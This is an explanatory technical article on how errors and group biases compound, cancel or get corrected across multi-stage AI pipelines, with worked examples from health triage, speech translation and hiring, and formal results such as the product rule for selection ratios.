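# How errors and group biases pass through pipelines of AI models into decisions

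## What is a pipeline of models, and how can it treat groups differently?

A pipeline of models is a system in which the output of one model or rule becomes the input of the next, and the last step is a decision. Much of the AI in daily use works this way. A phone assistant may turn speech into text and then pass the text to a classifier that identifies what the speaker wants. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) studies this kind of pipeline on German dialects. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car, in which a perception module locates the objects around the car, a prediction module forecasts their movements, and a planning module chooses a path. A chatbot that answers from a company's documents usually has a retriever, which selects a few documents, and a language model, which writes the answer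 from them. Researchers also use the broader term "compound AI system", which *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines as a system of multiple interacting components. This term also includes teams of AI agents.

Components make mistakes, often more for some groups than for others. The size of this gap at the start is a poor guide to its size in the final decision, because later steps can enlarge, shrink, reverse or correct it, depending on how the next component uses the output.

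### A worked example

A hypothetical health service receives messages from 2,000 people, 1,000 in each of two groups. A classifier (the upstream component) flags the messages that show urgent need, and a planner (the downstream component) uses the flags to allocate a limited number of home visits.

The share of people in need is 30% in group A and 40% in group B. The classifier flags 90% of the people in need in group A but only 60% of those in group B, perhaps because group B writes in a dialect that was rare in its training data. This share is the true positive rate, which medical papers call sensitivity and machine-learning papers often call recall. The false positive rate, which is the share of people not in need whom the classifier flags, is 5% in both groups. The classifier's error rates therefore depend on group, but only for people who are in need.

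A confusion matrix counts people by their true state and by the label they got. Here is one for each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need, flagged | 270 | 240 |
| In need, missed | 30 | 160 |
| Not in need, flagged | 35 | 30 |
| Not in need, not flagged | 665 | 570 |
| All flagged | 305 | 270 |

Group B has more need than group A but gets fewer flags, with a flag rate of 27.0% compared with 30.5%. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the four-fifths rule, a long-standing test in US employment law under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as adverse impact. Group B's flag rate is 89% of group A's, so the classifier would pass this test, which considers only flag rates, even though it misses four in ten of the people in group B who need a visit.

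Flag rates ignore who was really in need. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sets out standard fairness criteria, including statistical parity and equalized odds. Statistical parity, which compares flag rates, nearly holds here, but equalized odds, which compares true and false positive rates, fails badly. Equalized odds is the useful comparison for following an error down a pipeline, but it requires somebody to find out who was really in need in a sample of cases from every group.

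It can be hard to tell where in a pipeline a mistake happened. A real service similar to the invented one runs in India, where the non-profit Noora Health answers medical questions on WhatsApp from the families of new and expectant mothers. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model translates each message into English, and a model extracts symptoms from a vocabulary that clinicians wrote. Fixed rules then determine whether those symptoms amount to an emergency, and nurses review the result. This design lets staff trace a mistake to the stage where it happened. One message reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure was 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the system missed the emergency because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk.

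It is much harder to tell whether the chain works less well in some languages. It caught 87% of emergencies in Telugu and 73% in Punjabi, but the Punjabi test set had only 11 emergencies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 100%. Ferrara's objection to comparing single figures with a fixed threshold applies to samples like this, because small groups produce false alarms and real gaps in large groups can fall below the threshold.

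### Labels, scores and calibration

The flag in the worked example is a hard label, a single answer with no measure of how sure the classifier was. Many classifiers first compute a score, then assign a label based on whether the score passes a threshold. The choice of threshold affects both how many hazards are caught and how many false alarms are raised. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 triage tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. One controller caught 154 of these with 1,674 false alarms at one setting, and 4 with 6 false alarms at another, although its underlying ability to tell hazards from harmless messages was the same. The large language models in the test returned only a yes-or-no flag,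 so a later component had no threshold to move.

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a frequency, so that 70% of all messages with a score of 0.7 come from people in need. A yes-or-no flag can also be assigned a probability in this way. In the worked example, 190 of the 1,425 unflagged people are in need, so the probability for an unflagged person is 13% across the two groups combined. Group calibration requires the probability to be correct within each group, and 13% is not, because the true share is 4% in group A and 22% in group B. Among flagged people, about 89% are in need in both groups. With the separate figures for unflagged people, the planner still couldn't identify the 160 people in need whom the classifier missed in group B, but could estimate roughly how many there are.

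### Removed from the list, or entered as a fact

If the planner receives only the flagged messages, it cannot select any of the 160 missed people in group B, however good the planner is. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots with a retriever, where no later stage can recover a document that the retriever left out.

Suppose instead that the service counts flags to estimate how much need each group has, and divides the visits between the groups in proportion. Nobody drops out at this step, but false flags are counted as if they were true. Research on child development uses software labels in the same way. Software labels who is speaking in long recordings of infants, and researchers add up the labels to measure how much speech a child hears and produces. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025)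 examines cases where the software mistakes a child for an adult. The child's speech stays in the data but is counted as an adult's, and the error carries over into the effect sizes that researchers estimate.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) includes both kinds of use in its formal definition of a pipeline, which is a series of decision functions with a rule after each one for whether the person goes on. In a "filtering" pipeline, only people with a positive decision reach the next stage, as when an employer hires from among those it interviewed. In a "cumulative decisions" pipeline, later stages can use earlier results, as when a parole board considers a prisoner's risk score and sentence. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) makes a similar distinction for self-driving cars. It models misdetection, where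 an object is missing from what the controller receives, separately from measurement noise, where the object is present but has a wrong value.

The two uses need different mathematics. Removal calls for a product of conditional probabilities, because a person in need gets a visit only if the classifier flags them and the planner then picks them:

P(visit | in need) = true positive rate × P(visit | in need and flagged)

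The share of the group that is in need appears nowhere in this formula, and false positives matter only in so far as they use up visits. A measurement, on the other hand, is a sum. If p is the share of the group in need, then

flag rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

and misses pull the total down while false alarms push it up. In group A the 30 misses and 35 false alarms almost balance, so the flag rate of 30.5% is nearly the true 30%, even though 65 people have the wrong label. In group B there are 160 misses against 30 false alarms, and the flag rate comes out at 27.0% where the truth is 40%. A planner working from these totals would take group A for the needier one. The classifier's errors have reversed the order of the groups, which no product of pass rates would have revealed.

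Some systems fall between the two. In *KinyaMed* (2026), a system for sorting patients' messages, the urgency label only sets a message's place in the queue. Messages that the model could not classify go ahead of those it labelled urgent or routine, on the reasoning that a lack of evidence does not show that a patient is safe. A queue formally keeps everyone, but when there are too few visits for everyone in it, those at the back are in effect removed.

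### Compounding, cancelling and correcting

A disparity is a gap between groups in an error rate or an outcome. In the worked example, the true positive rate starts at 0.90 for one group and 0.60 for the other, and the planner can affect this gap in several ways.

A gap between groups compounds if it grows down the pipeline. Say the planner favours addresses near the clinic, where more of group A live, and so visits 80% of the flagged people in need in group A and 60% of those in group B. Overall, 72% of group A's people in need get a visit and 36% of group B's, so the gap has grown from 30 percentage points at the flagging stage to 36.

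A disparity in one component cancels out if another component has an opposite disparity that offsets it. Had the planner favoured outlying villages, where more of group B lives, the shares might have been 60% for group A and 90% for group B, and 54% of the people in need in each group would get a visit. The outcome would be equal, but the classifier would be as bad as before. This equality lasts until somebody changes a component. In hiring software, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, parsers, ranking models and thresholds change continually and often come from different companies.

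Correcting differs because it uses knowledge of the error. A service that knew 22% of group B's unflagged people were in need could have a nurse reread their 730 messages. If she found 120 of the 160 missed cases, group B's true positive rate would rise to 0.90, the same as group A's.

Downstream components do not always amplify upstream bias, as the planner that favours outlying villages shows, though some writers assume they do. For example, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, claims that this amplification happens "in any multi-stage pipeline". Testing the classifier alone cannot settle how the whole pipeline will treat different groups, because parts that are fair in isolation can form an unfair whole, as Dwork and Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018).

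### Difference or ratio

Whether a disparity has grown can also depend on how one measures it. In the textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model trained on synthetic hiring data selects 22.6% of men and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The chapter computes this gap in the two usual ways, as a difference (12 percentage points) and as a ratio (0.48). For a single stage, the choice between them is mostly one of presentation, but from one stage to the next, one measure can show the gap growing while the other shows it shrinking.

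Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the people in need in group A and 60% in group B, and the planner then selects 50% of those flagged people in group A and 40% in group B for a visit. The shares of people in need who get a visit are then 45% and 24%. Whether the planner has widened or narrowed the gap between the groups depends on how the gap is measured. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21, but the ratio of A to B grows from 1.5 to almost 1.9. Among people in need who go without help, the ratio of B to A falls from 4 after the classifier (40% against 10%) to about 1.4 after the planner (76% against 55%).

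Public health researchers have faced this problem for decades. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, give the example of infant deaths in the United States between 1950 and 1988. The gap between Black and White infants fell by nearly half, from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births. As a proportion of the White rate, the gap rose from 0.64 to 1.07, because the White rate fell faster than the gap. They show that the two measures can disagree only when both groups' rates move in the same direction. A pipeline stage that removes people meets this condition because it lowers everyone's chance of getting through. Disagreement is also more likely when one rate is much smaller than the other. In their calculation with random changes, the measures moved together 97% of the time for starting rates of 20% and 19%, but only half the time for 20% and 0.1%.

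*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios because differences understate gaps in rare outcomes. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.3% differ by only 0.2 percentage points, though one group bears three times the risk. Many legal standards, such as the four-fifths rule, are also ratios. Moonesinghe and Beckles see more value in the difference because, together with group sizes, it measures the burden on the population. They count a falling difference as progress even when the ratio rises. The difference is also useful for a service that hands out visits, because it converts directly into numbers of people. If the true positive rate is 30 points lower for group B than for group A, and 400 people in group B are in need, the classifier flags 120 fewer of them than it would at group A's rate.

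Anyone who claims that a pipeline widens or narrows a gap therefore has to say which measure they used and at which stage. Sharma and Molamohammadi found that rules on hiring software leave it unclear whether the four-fifths test applies at screening, at interview or at the final offer, and the same system can pass at screening and fail at the final offer.

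## How do errors accumulate from stage to stage, before groups are considered?

The simplest forecast for a pipeline rests on two assumptions. Errors at different stages are independent, so a failure at one stage tells you nothing about the chance of a failure at another. And there is no recovery, so the final answer is right only if every stage was right. The success rates of the stages then multiply:

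P(success) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₖ

where ρᵢ is the share of inputs that stage i handles correctly. Two stages that are each right 90% of the time give 81%, and ten stages at 95% give only 60%.

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves this formula, along with limits that hold even when errors are not independent. If later stages cannot correct earlier errors, a pipeline's success rate is at most that of its weakest stage and at least 1 minus the sum of the stages' error rates. Suppose two stages each fail on 100 of 1,000 inputs. If both fail on the same 100, 900 inputs come through. If the failures never overlap, 800 do. If the failures are independent, about 10 inputs fail at both stages and 810 come through. When errors are rare, the forecast that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case, and a real pipeline can exceed it by much more than it can fall short of it.

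### A translation system from 1994

Rayner, Carter and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994), tested the independence assumption on a system that translated spoken English about air travel into spoken Swedish. The technology is long obsolete, but the published counts trace 1,001 utterances through four stages. Recognition turned speech into text. Linguistic analysis worked out the meaning with a general grammar. Grammar specialization replaced the general grammar with a faster one that covered fewer sentences. Transfer and generation produced the Swedish text.

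Human judges checked the output of each stage. When a stage failed, the researchers corrected its output if they could and restarted the pipeline from there, which showed how the later stages would have performed on the same utterance without that error.

| Stage | Successes, no earlier error | Successes, earlier error corrected | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 789 of 1,001 | – | 21.2% |
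| Linguistic analysis | 706 of 789 | 135 of 212 | 15.9% |
| Grammar specialization | 653 of 706 | 101 of 135 | 10.3% |
| Transfer and generation | 539 of 653 | 119 of 188 | 21.8% |

If errors at the four stages were independent, the success rate would be 0.788 × 0.841 × 0.897 × 0.782 = 0.465, which is an error rate of 53.5%. (The counts put the error rate for linguistic analysis nearer to 16.0% than 15.9%, but the total still rounds to 53.5%.) The actual error rate was 46.2%, since 539 utterances passed all four stages. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the error rate by a factor of 1.16, or about 74 utterances.

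The gap arose because the failures overlapped, and a second failure on an utterance that had already failed does not add to the total. Linguistic analysis failed on 10.5% of the utterances that the system had recognized correctly, but on 36.3% of the misrecognized ones, even after the researchers had given it the right words. The later stages had the same pattern, with error rates 3.4 and 2.1 times as high after a corrected error. Recovery cannot explain the gap, because the count of 539 excludes every utterance that failed at any stage.

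Multiplying the stages' success rates does give the observed rate if each one covers only the utterances that reached that stage without an error. The product is then 0.788 × 0.895 × 0.925 × 0.825 = 0.538, exactly the observed success rate. The worked example used rates of this kind, because the planner's 80% was a share of the flagged people, not of everyone in need.

Length does not seem to explain why the same utterances caused trouble at every stage, even though long sentences are hard for every component. When Rayner and colleagues kept only the 688 utterances of ten words or fewer, the forecast error rate was 45.1% and the observed rate 37.8%, a slightly larger proportional gap than in the full set. They thought it more likely that all the components had learned from similar data, or that their builders had concentrated on common phrasings, so that an unusual sentence was unusual for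 every stage, but they did not test this. If they are right, the overlap in failures lowers the average error rate but puts people who speak in an unusual way at a disadvantage.

### Errors that later stages survive

The other way a pipeline can do better than forecast is by recovering from errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me the Answer*, built a system that finds items on dashboards, which are screens showing several charts. If a user asks it to "find the highest bar in the lower right bar chart", one component crops the image to that chart and another locates the bar within the crop.

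The chart finder was right on 376 of 414 requests. The element finder, when given the correct chart, was right on 252 of the 414. If the two stages' errors were independent, the system would succeed on 90.8% × 60.9% = 55.3% of requests. It succeeded on 58.0%, or 240 requests. The extra successes came from requests where the chart finder was wrong but the final answer was still right, which happened in 14 of 38 cases. Hard inputs do not explain the difference this time, because the element finder, when given the correct chart, did at least as well on the requests the chart finder got wrong (27 of 38) as on the rest (225 of 376).

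This is possible because the researchers counted a crop as correct only if its overlap with the true chart was more than half of the area the two covered together. A badly drawn crop could fail this test and still contain the bar. Conversely, in 15 cases both components passed their own tests and the system still failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to crops that passed the overlap test but left out the part of the chart that mattered. A stage's error rate depends on how errors are defined, and that definition may not match what the next stage needs.

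Some upstream errors hardly matter, depending on the final task. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) draws on earlier measurements of how many wrong words a later component can tolerate. Researchers have known since the early 1990s that software that only has to identify the topic of a conversation can tolerate a high word error rate. Summarization and question answering are more sensitive. Some models get worse after very few errors, while others get worse only once 20% or 30% of the words are wrong.

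In *PARSA-Bench*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Persian. They compared how well a model transcribed each recording with how well it did other tasks on that recording. Results worsened steadily as transcription worsened on tasks that depend on carrying over the exact content, but transcription quality made little difference on multiple-choice reasoning. Each was a single model that processed sound directly, with no transcript passed between components, so the evidence for pipelines is indirect.

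### Testing a stage with correct input

Researchers measure the effect of upstream errors by running a component twice, once on the previous component's output and once on correct input prepared by people. The difference between the two scores shows how much upstream errors lower the component's performance. The component's own errors account for the gap between its score on correct input and a perfect score.

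Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, cite an example from semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The labeller relies on a parse, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. With correct parses, one system scored 91.2 out of 100 on the F-measure, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. With automatic parses it scored 80.0. So 11.2 points went to parsing errors and 8.8 to the labeller itself. If the parser fails to group the words that fill a role, the labeller has nothing to attach the label to. (Finkel and colleagues' remedy was to pass on a sample of possible parses instead of a single best one.)

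The test can also separate the effects of several upstream components. Hagiwara and Tanner (2024), in *Project MOSLA*, recorded two years of online language lessons and built a pipeline to annotate them. One component cuts the recording into utterances, another identifies the language of each utterance, and a speech recognizer transcribes it. They replaced the human annotations with automatic ones step by step and measured the share of characters that the recognizer got wrong:

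| Input to the speech recognizer | Arabic | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cuts, human language labels | 23% | 27% | 16% |
| Human cuts, automatic language labels | 28% | 27% | 17% |
| Everything automatic | 34% | 33% | 31% |

Automatic cutting lowered performance by 14 percentage points in Chinese and 6 in each of the other languages. Yet when Hagiwara and Tanner scored the cutting component by itself, it did best in Chinese and worst in Spanish. Language identification was slightly less accurate for Chinese than for Arabic, but its mistakes reduced performance by 5 points in Arabic and only 1 in Chinese. Someone using only the components' own scores to decide which one to repair would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

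Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, applied the test to a newer design, in which a speech recognizer passes a spoken question to a large language model. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise, and compared the models' answers to the transcripts with their answers to the original text. Four language models kept about 99% of their original score in light noise and about 67% in the heaviest noise, when about half the characters were wrong. The strongest and weakest models lost similar proportions, which suggests that the transcripts had lost information that a better model could not restore. Warning the models that the question might contain transcription errors and asking them to infer what the speaker meant did not help either. It made almost no difference for two of the four, and one of the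 others got noticeably worse.

The average does not show how unevenly transcription errors affect questions. In one case, a single wrong character turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first" dynasty. Among 1,206 transcripts with one wrong character, one of the models gave the exact answer 53% of the time, compared with 73% for the original questions. The two sets of questions are not matched, so some of that difference may come from harder questions, but a low character error rate does not guarantee that a transcript preserves the question's meaning.

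Testing a component on correct input can make it look worse than it is in service. In the 1994 counts, linguistic analysis failed on 15.9% of all 1,001 utterances when it was given the right words. It failed on 10.5% of the utterances that recognition had transcribed correctly, because recognition had already failed on many of the hard ones.

Correcting every mistake at once doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning*, Lê and Fokkens (2017) took a parser that builds its diagram of a sentence through a long series of decisions and corrected one wrong decision at a time, rerunning the parser after each correction. Correcting earlier decisions eliminated 1,399 (27%) of the 5,177 wrong decisions. Sometimes a correction caused new mistakes instead.

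### Where the errors start in a three-stage filter

Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, studied a pipeline whose later stages cannot correct earlier errors. One classifier decides whether a tweet is offensive. If it is, a second decides whether the insult has a target, and if it does, a third decides whether the target is a person, a group or something else. If the first classifier labels an offensive tweet as harmless, it never reaches the other two.

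The pipeline classified 71.7% of 1,321 tweets correctly at every level. Ren and colleagues report that 19.6% of all errors started with the first classifier, and conclude that no improvement to later stages could fix these errors.

The 19.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. A strict accuracy of 71.7% means about 374 wrong tweets, and 19.6% of those is 73, so the first classifier would have been wrong on only 5.5% of all tweets. But its macro-F1 on the same data, an average of its F-measures for offensive and harmless tweets, was about 0.77. With a third of the tweets offensive, this implies errors on roughly 20% of all tweets. The 19.6% is therefore more likely a share of all tweets. The first classifier would then account for about 259 of the 374 errors, or 69%, and the later classifiers could not correct most of the pipeline's errors. This would also fit the design,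 since two thirds of the tweets are harmless and need only the first decision.

### Random and systematic error

Many components pass on a number instead of a yes or no, and a number can be slightly or badly wrong. What happens next depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Suppose a model estimates how long a home visit will take, and a scheduler then adjusts the estimate for the time of day. Each has a bias, b₁ or b₂, which is its average error, and adds random noise with a variance of σ₁² or σ₂². If the scheduler carries the model's error through unchanged and the noise is independent, the average squared error of the final figure is

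(b₁ + b₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² = b₁² + b₂² + 2·b₁·b₂ + σ₁² + σ₂²

Independent random errors are as likely to offset each other as to reinforce each other, so only their variances add. The biases add directly, and squaring their sum produces the cross term 2·b₁·b₂, which is positive when the biases have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

Let the biases be 3 and 4 minutes in size, and let the noise have standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes:

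| | Both too low | Model too low, scheduler too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total bias | −7 minutes | +1 minute |
| Cross term | +24 | −24 |
| Squared bias | 49 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 25 | 25 |
| Average squared error | 74 | 26 |

The components are equally inaccurate in both columns, but the average squared error is almost three times as large when their biases are in the same direction. The difference is greater over 100 visits because noise largely averages out and bias does not. When both estimates are too low, the service runs about 700 minutes short, give or take 50. When the biases are in opposite directions, it has about 100 minutes to spare, also give or take 50. This second result depends on the biases partly cancelling. If an engineer removes the model's bias and leaves the scheduler alone, the total bias rises from 1 minute per visit to 4.

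Later stages can also magnify or shrink an error. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives a general limit on the final error by multiplying each stage's own largest error by the most that later stages can magnify it, then adding the results. If the model is off by at most 3 minutes, and the scheduler doubles any error it receives and adds up to 4 minutes of its own, the result is off by at most 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 minutes. If the scheduler halves the error it receives, the limit is 5.5 minutes. This is the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction.

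How often biases push in the same direction has to be measured. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross term to explain why people misjudge how another group would react to a comment. An older person guessing what young people make of the slang word "slay" may picture the wrong young people, and may also read the word by their own standards, as something violent. Both mistakes push the guess the same way. In the paper's data, people did predict the other sex's reactions less accurately than their own sex's, especially when women predicted men's. But the experiment measured only the total bias, so a single large bias could have produced the same result.

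## When each stage selects people, do the gaps multiply?

When each stage of a pipeline drops some people, the ratios between groups multiply. For example, the classifier's ratio between groups A and B is 1.5, and the ratio for the planner that favours addresses near the clinic is 1.33, so the ratio in the final visits is 2.

Bower and colleagues proved the general rule in 2017. They start from equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of a positive decision whatever their group. They then let a decision favour the minority by a factor of 1 + ε, so a qualified minority member has at least 1 + ε times the chance of a qualified majority member. They wanted to describe deliberate boosts that make up for past bias, but the same arithmetic applies to bias against the minority, with a negative ε.

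### The product rule

Take a firm that interviews some applicants and then hires some of the people it interviewed. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Among people qualified for the job, the interview stage favours the minority by a factor of 1 + ε.
2. Among people qualified for the job who got an interview, the hiring stage favours the minority by a factor of 1 + δ.
3. The firm hires nobody without an interview.

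Let a₁ be the share of qualified majority applicants who get an interview, and a₂ the share of those interviewees who get the job. Let b₁ and b₂ be the same shares for the minority. By the third assumption, everyone who gets the job has passed both stages, so a qualified applicant's chance of the job is a₁ × a₂ in the majority and b₁ × b₂ in the minority. The first two assumptions say that

(1 + ε) × a₁ ≤ b₁ and (1 + δ) × a₂ ≤ b₂

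None of these numbers is negative, so the two inequalities can be multiplied together:

(1 + ε)(1 + δ) × a₁a₂ ≤ b₁b₂

The whole pipeline therefore favours the minority by a factor of at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ). For example, if each of the two stages gives the minority a 5% advantage, the combined advantage is 10.25%. The proof does not require the stages to be independent, because a₂ and b₂ cover only people who have already passed the first stage.

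Bower and colleagues illustrate the rule with 100 equally qualified applicants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority. The firm interviews 20 and hires 2. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

| Interview stage | Hiring stage | Interviewed (majority, minority) | Hired (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the minority's chance | Neutral | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
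| Neutral | Triples the minority's chance | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Triples it | Cuts it to a third | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| Cuts it to a third | Triples it | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 |

A boost has the same effect on hiring whichever stage applies it. In the last two rows, the hiring stage undoes what the interview stage did, and the minority gets a tenth of the jobs, which is its share of the applicants.

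In the last row, the late repair works only on average. Each minority applicant has about a 7% chance of an interview. If those chances are independent, the firm interviews no minority applicants in nearly half of all rounds, and favouring them at the hiring stage then has no effect.

### When the first stage judges something else

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy because it concerns people who are qualified for the job, while an interview stage usually judges whether someone has a good CV. Bower and colleagues point out that a person can have the skills for a job but a poor CV, perhaps because nobody showed them how to write one.

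Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job, but only 60 of them in the minority have a good CV, compared with 90 in the majority. A screener that interviews everyone with a good CV, and nobody else, is fair by its own standard, but it passes 90% of the people who could do the job in the majority and 60% in the minority. If the hiring stage then treats all interviewees alike, that 3-to-2 ratio stays the same.

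The health service would have this problem if it tested the classifier against the wrong label, such as "the message sounds urgent" instead of "the person needs a visit". The classifier could then have equal true positive rates in both groups and still miss many more people who need a visit in the group that describes its symptoms less dramatically. Bower and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable when one organization controls every stage. It is less safe when one company supplies the screening software and another makes the decision.

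### The same pass rates with different overlap

The product rule uses second-stage pass rates among people who passed the first stage. Developers often have each component's pass rate on a common test set instead. These rates do not determine the final gap, because it also depends on how often the components fail the same people.

Suppose two stages, each tested on everyone, pass 90% of qualified people in group A and 80% in group B.

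| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 1.13 |
| Two stages, independent errors | 81% | 64% | 17 points | 1.27 |
| Two stages that fail the same people | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 1.13 |
| Two stages, independent errors, second gap reversed | 72% | 72% | 0 points | 1.00 |

If both stages reject the same people, the second stage removes nobody new, and the gap between groups does not change. The product rule still holds, because the second stage passes 100% of the people in each group who passed the first.

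The overlap can also differ between groups. Under Aksu's limits for pipelines without recovery, group A's final rate can be anywhere from 80% to 90% and group B's from 60% to 80%, so the final gap can range from 0 to 30 percentage points. The gap is zero if the two stages fail the same people in group B but entirely different people in group A.

Overlap can differ because some groups are more mixed than others. Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which a classifier accepts 75% of each of two groups. In the uniform group, everyone has a 75% chance. In the mixed group, half the people are certain to be accepted and half have a 50% chance. If everyone gets two independent tries and needs only one success, 93.75% of the uniform group succeed but only 87.5% of the mixed group. If they need to succeed both times, 56.25% of the uniform group succeed and 62.5% of the mixed group. The mixed group's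 failures all fall on the same half of its members, which raises the group's success rate when people have to pass twice and lowers it when one pass is enough. So a classifier that accepts two groups at the same rate can still produce a gap in either direction when a pipeline uses it twice.

The choice between measuring the gap as a difference or as a ratio matters more in a longer pipeline. Suppose the stages are independent and each passes 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The ratio grows at every stage, but the difference peaks at 27 points after six stages and then shrinks as fewer people remain in either group. After 20 stages, 12% of group A and 1% of group B remain. The difference is 11 points, close to the 10 points after the first stage, but a qualified person in group A is more than ten times as likely to get through.

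The row with the reversed gap also has a practical drawback, because groups can have equal final rates despite quite unequal treatment along the way. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two-stage hiring committees of language-model agents assess CVs that differed only in details such as a career break. The agents expressed more suspicion about candidates with a break and asked for more sceptical checks on them, but the final outcomes differed little.

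### What a later stage can repair

A later stage can favour the group that did badly earlier, but it cannot raise that group's final rate above the share of the group that reached that stage. In the worked example, if the planner sees only flagged messages, group B's final rate can be at most 60%. The only way to equalize the groups is then to bring group A down to 60%.

Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, take the tests in a screening process as fixed and let the firm change only who moves on, depending on a person's group and test result. Their "opportunity ratio" policy finds the group whose qualified members are least likely to pass all the tests. It then drops people at random from the other groups at the first stage until qualified people in every group have the same chance of reaching the end. Blum and colleagues prove that no other policy with equal opportunity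 has higher precision, which is the share of people reaching the end who are qualified.

Under this policy, the health service would visit a random two thirds of the people flagged in group A and everyone flagged in group B. It could instead bring group B up to 90% by also visiting some people in that group whom the classifier did not flag. Since the planner cannot tell these unflagged people apart, it would have to visit a random 75% of them.

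| Policy | Visits | In need and visited, A | In need and visited, B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 575 | 270 (90%) | 240 (60%) | 89% |
| Two thirds of flagged A, all flagged B | 473 | 180 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 89% |
| All flagged, plus 75% of unflagged B | about 1,120 | 270 (90%) | 360 (90%) | 56% |

The opportunity ratio policy achieves equality by withholding visits from 90 people in group A who need them, without helping anyone in group B. This is a poor result for a health service, though it would suit a firm that mainly wants to avoid wasting interviews. The third policy helps 120 more people in group B but needs nearly twice as many visits. Having a nurse reread the unflagged messages is much cheaper than either policy because it adds information about who was missed, which no rule for allocating visits can do.

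Blum and colleagues also show that treating the groups differently can sometimes avoid this loss. In their example, the first test passes 75% of qualified people and no unqualified people in group A, but 50% of qualified people and 25% of unqualified people in group B. The second test has the same pass rates with the groups swapped. If everyone has to pass both tests, 37.5% of qualified people in each group get through. If each group takes only the test that works better for it, 75% of them get through, and still nobody unqualified does. Each stage on its own would look very unfair, because one group skips it entirely.

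A firm can only do this if it is allowed to use group membership, and a fair policy that ignores group membership can do much worse. Blum and colleagues found cases where the best such policy skips every test. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) also showed, in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, that if tests are noisier for one group than another, an employer cannot give both groups the same number of tests, apply the same rule and get the same outcomes.

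Even without any bias, a later stage can turn a tiny gap into a total one. Of the people the classifier flags, 88.5% in group A and 88.9% in group B are in need. If a planner has 200 visits to assign and is designed to reach as many people in need as possible using only these averages, it would assign all 200 to group B. Blum and colleagues argue for regulating the whole process mainly because of this effect, since expensive interviews give an employer a reason to interview only people from the group with slightly better odds.

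### Why an equal shortlist does not stay equal

The hiring table included a second stage that undid the first by disadvantaging the minority. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that an unbiased second stage can also undo the first.

In one model of hiring, fewer women than men apply for a job, and an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of each. This requires a lower cut-off for women, so the shortlisted women have lower screening scores on average than the shortlisted men. A manager then hires the people she rates highest, regardless of gender. If her criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, the lower screening scores don't matter, and half the people she hires are women. If her criteria are identical to the algorithm's, she ranks the candidates by the same scores, and the equal shortlist has no effect on whom she hires.

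Real jobs fall in between. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated an average correlation of 0.43 between the two sets of criteria from records of about 799,000 applications to eight US technology firms. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were the minority. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, where recruiters and managers tend to look for the same things in a CV, women made up only 36% of the finalists.

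The simulation depends on scores that the researchers inferred, because the firms had recorded only which candidates advanced. Their model of the managers' decisions was not very accurate. When it compared a candidate a manager had advanced with one she had rejected, it ranked the advanced candidate higher 68% of the time. The direction of the effect follows from the theory, but the exact percentages are less certain.

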